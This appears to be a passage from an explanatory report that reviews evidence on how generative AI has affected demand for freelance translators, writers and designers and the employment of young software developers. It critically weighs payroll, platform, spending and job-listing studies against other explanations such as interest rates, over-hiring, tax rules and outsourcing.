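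The researchers used Shapley values to measure how much each part contributed. A Shapley value is the average of what a part adds over every order in which the parts could enter the model. Suppose a model predicts two contracts for a translator with no information, five with only the profile, three with only the price, and seven with both. The profile adds three contracts if it enters first (5 − 2) and four if it enters second (7 − 3), so its Shapley value is 3.5. The same method gives the price a value of 1.5, and the two values add up to the five extra contracts.

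Siddiq and Zhang then compared occupations by their exposure to AI, which is the share of tasks that a language model could help someone do in half the time or less. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed category got 7.0% fewer contracts than they would have if they had followed an unexposed one. The combined contribution of the three profile parts fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the changes were larger:

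- Contracts fell by 9.6%.
- The contribution of profiles fell by 10.1%.
- The contribution of price rose by 1.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence about clients' choices than they seem, because a profile also reveals a person's occupation. If demand for translation falls, the word "translator" in a profile becomes a sign of fewer contracts. The measured contribution of translators' profiles then falls even if clients choose between translators exactly as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge part of this problem, which is that the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so at least one must fall when demand does. They therefore put more emphasis on the rise in price's contribution.

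The researchers divided freelancers into a stronger and a weaker half by how much their profiles had raised predicted demand before ChatGPT. In the year to March 2026, the stronger half lost about 10% of its contracts relative to the weaker half in the most exposed category, beyond any such change in an unexposed one. The more expensive half of freelancers lost about 8% relative to the cheaper half. If clients had begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality, demand should have shifted toward the more expensive freelancers.

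Chance could still explain either result on its own. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among 102 types of work, they got a gap at least as large as the observed one for profiles in about 17% of runs and for price in about 12%. But both gaps were that large, and in the predicted direction, in only 0.5% of runs.

The exposure scores also limit what the study can show about designers and programmers. Translation scores 0.80 and most writing about 0.62, but web development scores 0.31, most other software development 0.05 and graphic design zero. The scores measure what a language model can do without other software, so they leave out image generators. The low score for software also looks badly out of date now that coding agents exist. The study effectively treats logo designers as unaffected by AI, so if image generators reduced their work, it underestimates the losses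 among translators and writers.

The results for translation and writing fit the theory's prediction for a job that loses its expert tasks. Skill matters less, and cheaper freelancers do better relative to expensive ones. The theory also predicts that new people will enter, but Siddiq and Zhang studied only freelancers who already had a contract in 2022. Those freelancers' contracts may have fallen because clients needed less work or because newcomers took some of it, so the study can't show whether untrained people are winning jobs.

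The results may also be compatible with better pay for the remaining jobs. Clients could be doing the easiest work themselves and hiring cheaper people who use AI for some of the rest. But reputation still matters in some markets. On the Chinese commission site Mihuashi, established artists won nearly all the orders in the months after a free image generator appeared.

### Freelancers who earn more with AI

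Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) provides the most favourable evidence for freelancers. Spending on AI-related work on the site grew 25% in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and freelancers who did this work earned over 40% more per hour than others. Earnings in graphic and presentation design, product design and several other fields grew by more than 5%. Upwork reports losses in content writing, market research and photography, but describes them as a small part of its business.

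An independent study, *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025), supports the claim that some freelancers gained. It sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills. According to a summary in *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew.

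Much AI-related work consists of building AI systems, and the people who can do it were well paid before ChatGPT. The 40% premium therefore does not mean that an illustrator who learns to use an image generator can charge 40% more. A matched event study of freelancers who learned to use AI would give a better estimate.

Upwork also reports that freelancers whose jobs are at least a quarter coding earn 11% more "for the same jobs" than in November 2022. US consumer prices rose by about 8% between then and mid-2025, so the real gain is around 3%. Upwork doesn't explain how it decided which jobs were the same. If it compared broad categories, the loss of low-paid routine jobs could account for the whole rise.

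The growth in design is harder to dismiss because it goes against the idea that image generators have steadily destroyed this work, and it is more recent than the studies by Hui and colleagues and Demirci and colleagues. But one year of growth doesn't show whether designers have recovered what they lost earlier, and total earnings can rise while many designers earn less. Upwork also has a strong interest in showing that people still hire freelancers, because it takes a fee from their work.

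Some freelance jobs that seem to have disappeared may now be listed under another category. A client who once posted a web development job might now post one for AI app integration. Upwork also describes clients who hire people to build things with Lovable or Bolt, which doesn't necessarily require traditional coding skills. These jobs are the clearest opening for untrained makers in any of these sources, but Upwork doesn't report how many there are, what they pay or whether the people who win them have any training.

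### Where the clients went

The studies based on freelance platforms have no data on what clients do after they leave. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, observes that many people who would once have hired a freelancer to design a logo or polish a speech now open ChatGPT. Consistent with this, Demirci and colleagues found that job posts fell more in types of work that people often searched for together with "ChatGPT". But some of those searches could have come from freelancers looking for ways to work faster.

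Stevens offers more direct evidence by looking at what companies buy. The data come from Ramp, a business payments company that employs Stevens. The study covers firms that paid for freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of them spent nothing on those sites. Freelance sites' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

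Some of these firms would have stopped hiring freelancers anyway, because a company that paid for a new website in 2022 may not need another for years. A sample of firms chosen because they were hiring freelancers will almost always show some decline. But the firms that had relied more on freelancers also increased their AI spending more, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Stevens estimates that the firms most dependent on freelance sites spent three cents more on AI for every dollar less they spent on freelancers. For the next most dependent group, the figure was 30 cents. Stevens interprets the lower figure as a huge cost saving, but the calculation uses shares of each firm's total spending. If a start-up whose only large expense is a freelance designer rents an office, the designer's share of spending falls even if the designer's pay stays the same. The three cents also exclude the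 time employees spend writing prompts and checking results.

The payments don't show what firms used the AI for. A firm that stopped paying a logo designer might have bought AI for customer service. The study also counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it misses subscriptions to tools such as Lovable, Canva or Figma, which a client would be more likely to use for a website or a brochure.

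Demand on freelance platforms fell for some kinds of work, most clearly writing. Some clients probably now make the work themselves, but nobody has measured how many. Others may have given the job to an employee, gone directly to a freelancer they already knew, or posted fewer jobs because a freelancer with AI can do more in the same time. A freelancer hired directly might earn more because the platform no longer takes a fee.

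Researchers could find out whether clients now make the work themselves by asking people who bought a logo or a small website through a freelance platform in 2021 what they did the next time they needed one. They would also need to ask whether the client was satisfied and how many hours the work took. A designer who lost a café's business to a cheaper freelancer might win it back with a lower price, but if the café's owner now makes posters in a few minutes with an image generator, the designer would have to offer something the owner can't make.

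## Employment of young and experienced developers and designers

Freelancers lose income as soon as clients stop posting jobs, but an employer that needs less programming or design can keep its staff and leave the next vacancy unfilled. Among people who seek permanent jobs, AI would therefore at first mainly affect those looking for their first one.

### Payroll records to June 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published the paper in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026 with nearly a year of extra data.

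The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using scores from an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated the tasks that make up each occupation. As in Siddiq and Zhang's freelance study, a task counts as 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, but here a task counts as 0.5 if halving the time would require extra software built around the model. If four of a job's ten equally important tasks count as 1 and two count as 0.5, the job scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5. They then sorted occupations into five groups by score. Software developers and accountants are in the most exposed group, graphic designers are in the second, and plumbers are in the least exposed.

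Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by 4% in the most exposed group, so the records show no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. For workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. A little over half of this gap is due to a fall in employment in exposed occupations, and the rest is due to growth among the less exposed peers. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%.

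Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Base pay hardly changed, though the data exclude bonuses and company shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. They found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks to Claude, but they found no such pattern where people tend to use it to learn or to improve their own work. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why interest rates would affect these two groups of occupations differently. The researchers still call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

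### Young developers and all developers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll results every month. In July 2026 it reported large employment declines among software developers aged 22–25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. The August revision charts developer employment by age but gives no percentages.

Press reports often say that young developers' employment fell by nearly 20%. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) attributes this figure to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and dates the fall from 2024. The first version of the payroll study also found a fall of nearly 20%, but from late 2022 to July 2025. The two figures probably come from the same records, because the Index's 16% decline for all exposed young workers matches an earlier estimate from the payroll study. If so, they aren't independent evidence,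 and the starting date in the press reports may be wrong.

Autor and Thompson expected AI to lower the pay of entry-level programmers and thought it might increase their number. So far, the payroll data show fewer young developers, and their base pay has grown somewhat faster than that of older developers. Employers may have cut back most on their lowest-paid recruits, which alone would raise young developers' average pay.

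In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used a national household survey to study coders of all ages. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill. This group makes up about 3.7% of US workers, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*.

Coders might be doing badly only because the industries that employ them are. To check this, Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. Suppose 60% of coders work in banking, which grows by 5%, and 40% work in software services, which shrinks by 5%. Coder employment should then grow by

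0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × (−5%) = 1%.

If coder employment actually falls by 2%, the other three percentage points must come from something that affects coders in particular. With this adjustment, Crane and Soto found that coder employment still grew after ChatGPT came out, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before.

In economic theory, AI could either raise or lower the employment of developers. Suppose AI lets each developer produce 50% more software. Employers then need a third fewer developers for the same output, but if software gets cheaper and customers want twice as much, they need a third more. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that past productivity gains increased the number of developers by raising demand in this way. Crane and Soto think such growth in demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

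### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax rules and outsourcing

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Borrowing became more expensive just as technology companies were finding they had hired too many people during the pandemic. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the rate rise but before ChatGPT came out. It adds that AI models were very limited in 2022.

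Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22–25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17 |
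| Share of job ads offering remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 (borderline significance) |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | 8 (could be due to chance) |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the researchers measured sensitivity with pre-2020 data, which may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against interest rates as the cause.

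Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell further than a correction of pandemic over-hiring would predict. Relative to employment in the least exposed occupations, it rose by about 13 points during the pandemic, returned to roughly its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and then fell by another 17 or 18 points. Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the gap. In a slightly different sample, leaving out technology firms reduces it only from 19 to 17 points.

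A US tax rule that took effect in 2022 made software development more expensive by requiring companies to spread the deduction for its cost over several years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on American developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 even though it had only broken even. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the employment gap between young and experienced workers also exists outside technology. In July 2025, Congress restored the full first-year deduction for work done in the United States, and the gap has widened since then.

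Outsourcing is harder to rule out. Once a team works remotely, a manager may hire a beginner in another country instead of a local one. Outsourcing can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But a study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online profiles and job ads, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI.

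The checks are more convincing for young office workers in general than for developers. Removing developers from the data shows that young workers' employment fell in other occupations too, but it can't show why developers' own employment fell. Software companies did over-hire, the tax rule did apply to them, and programming is easy to do from another country, so any of these could have contributed. Crane and Soto's adjustment removes the effect of industry-wide slumps, but it wouldn't account for a bank that had over-hired only programmers.

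A general hiring slowdown would also reduce young workers' employment more than older workers'. Suppose a company has 100 developers aged 22–25, evenly spread by age. About 25 turn 26 each year, so the company must hire 25 beginners a year to keep the group at 100. If it hires only 20, the group shrinks by 5% without any dismissals, while the older group keeps growing. *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment company Apollo, blames this kind of market for young people's difficulties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a slowdown could hit exposed occupations harder, because people usually enter them after university. But they found a similar gap among workers aged 18–21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that the slowdown isn't the only cause.

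Adjusting for degrees halves the gap, perhaps because pandemic disruption left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI is also good at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. AI could therefore explain about 9 to 18 points of the gap, or less if something else also contributes.

ADP's customers aren't typical of all employers either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but 2 in a large national survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources' results are much closer for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Many developers work in those industries, so the ADP data probably reflect developers' employment better than employment across the whole economy.

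### Studies that found little or no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, to official employment records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported benefits, but a difference-in-differences comparison found no effect on earnings or hours for individual workers or whole workplaces. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, another version of the research, rules out effects larger than 2% after two years and reports the same result for early-career jobs.

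The early-career result challenges the idea that chatbots had already reduced entry-level work by 2024. However, comparing people or workplaces that use AI with those that don't can miss changes that affect both. If every software company expects to need fewer beginners, even those without chatbots may stop recruiting them. The records also end just before interactive coding agents arrived. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab adjusted for as many other factors as it could, the US decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab reports that earlier declines probably had other causes.

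More recent US data are also less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

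This contradicts the payroll study less directly than it seems to. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed. Recent graduates also include nurses and teachers, whose job prospects could hide a fall in programming jobs. Still, some graduates are struggling. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without getting an offer. That graduate was looking for work as a data analyst, though, and economists disagree about how much of graduates' difficulty finding work is due to AI.

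### The recovery in software job listings

Software job listings were rising again by 2026. US listings for software developers rose by almost 15% from late February 2025 to mid-2026, while all listings fell by 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Tech Times UK took these figures from CNBC.

Even after this rise, there were 27.5% fewer software listings than in February 2020. If the 2020 level is 100, listings must have risen from about 63 in February 2025 (72.5 / 1.15) to 72.5, closing only about a quarter of the gap. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) describes a technology hiring freeze that had entered its third year by mid-2025. It also found that the number of people in technology jobs had fallen only slightly in 2024, so the freeze had mostly hurt people looking for work.

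Most of the recovery in job listings between May 2025 and May 2026 was in senior roles, which accounted for 71% of the increase, leaving 29% for everyone below senior level. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and some of these were also senior roles. Whether beginners fell behind depends on what share of listings was already senior. For example, if half of 100 listings were senior and the total rose to 110, senior listings would have grown by 14% and the others by 6%. If 71% were already senior, both groups would have grown at the same rate.

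According to Fortune (2026), more than 47% of Indeed's software listings in April 2026 mentioned AI somewhere in the ad, though not necessarily in the job title.

Indeed notes that the recovery began at about the time Anthropic launched Claude Code, but warns that this doesn't prove a connection. Interest rates fell and the tax rule changed during the same period. Software's share of listings also rose in most of the other large economies Indeed examined, though not in Germany or France, so the US tax change can't be the whole explanation.

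More job listings don't necessarily mean more hires. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and on job changes in the United States. Engineering openings rose by 44% from January 2024, while hiring fell by 17%. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired in 2022. Rachitsky thinks companies are struggling to find good engineers. A study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that employers may also be posting more ads with less intention to hire, because AI makes ads easier to write.

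The recovery may also be weakening at technology companies. In March 2026, *State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) described engineering openings as the highest in years. By November there were fewer openings than in March, and they had grown only 2.5% over the past year. The job site Indeed covers employers of all kinds, so its listings could keep rising even if technology companies post fewer.

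### Designers' jobs

There is much less evidence on designers than on developers. Graphic designers, art directors and industrial designers are all in the second most exposed group in the payroll study, so they contribute to its 19% gap. But that group also includes lawyers, financial analysts and sales managers, and the study has no separate result for designers, so young designers could have done much better or worse than the average.

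Interface designers are even harder to identify. The payroll study uses the US government's 2010 list of occupations, which has no separate code for them. The 2018 list has one, but it puts them under computer occupations and graphic designers under arts occupations. Counting designers' jobs would therefore require combining figures from both groups.

In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment would grow between 2024 and 2034 by 2% for graphic designers, 7% for web developers and digital designers, and 15% for software developers. These projections do not measure how many jobs have been lost or gained since image generators and app builders arrived.

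Private data suggest that the job market for designers at technology companies is weak. Rachitsky's November report describes design as "at a record low". EMSNow's *Flatter, leaner, more technical*, using data from the investment company SignalFire, finds that engineering did better than design at large technology companies. SignalFire groups product managers with designers among the roles that fared worse, but Rachitsky finds that demand for product managers has grown fastest.

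Data on large technology companies also leave out many designers, such as graphic designers at packaging firms or local newspapers. The freelance studies cover another group of designers, and their findings differ on whether demand for freelance design work fell. Higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain weak demand at technology companies. Nobody has tested these explanations for designers as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for young workers.

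### Whether programming and design jobs are merging

A designer with a coding agent can now build a working page instead of just a mockup, and a programmer can ask an AI tool for a layout. Companies might therefore replace two specialists with one person who does both jobs. EMSNow reports that technology companies are moving away from the highly specialised roles they created in 2021, but this is an investor's view rather than a count of merged jobs.

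Merging design and programming jobs would also make the employment figures harder to interpret. Suppose a company with four designers and six programmers changes two of the designers' titles to "product engineer". A count by job title would show that design employment had halved and engineering employment had risen by a third, though the same ten people still worked there. If the company then cut two jobs, the figures wouldn't show whether AI had replaced designers or programmers.

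Crane and Soto note that official statistics may also miss people who start writing code with AI while working in other occupations. Many of Lovable's users do this. To measure whether occupations are merging, researchers would need to follow the same employees for several years and record their tasks as well as their titles.

### Fewer computing students

Students seem to have noticed the weaker job market. Enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell in autumn 2026, and graduate programmes have lost a larger share of their students than undergraduate ones. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students can't explain the fall.

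The figures are good evidence that fewer people want to study computing, but not that AI has destroyed the jobs they would have taken. A student who reads that AI will replace programmers may choose another subject whether or not the prediction is right. Some students may have moved to AI or data science courses that universities count separately. Graduate computing programmes also depend heavily on international students, so visa rules may have contributed to the larger fall there.

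The fall in enrolment also came too late to explain the payroll results. Most students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, so their choices could not have reduced the number of young developers by June 2026. If companies want more beginners again by 2030, they may struggle to find them, and graduates could have an easier start than those of 2026. Enrolment figures don't measure how many of the people who chose nursing or accounting instead will make software anyway, using AI tools.
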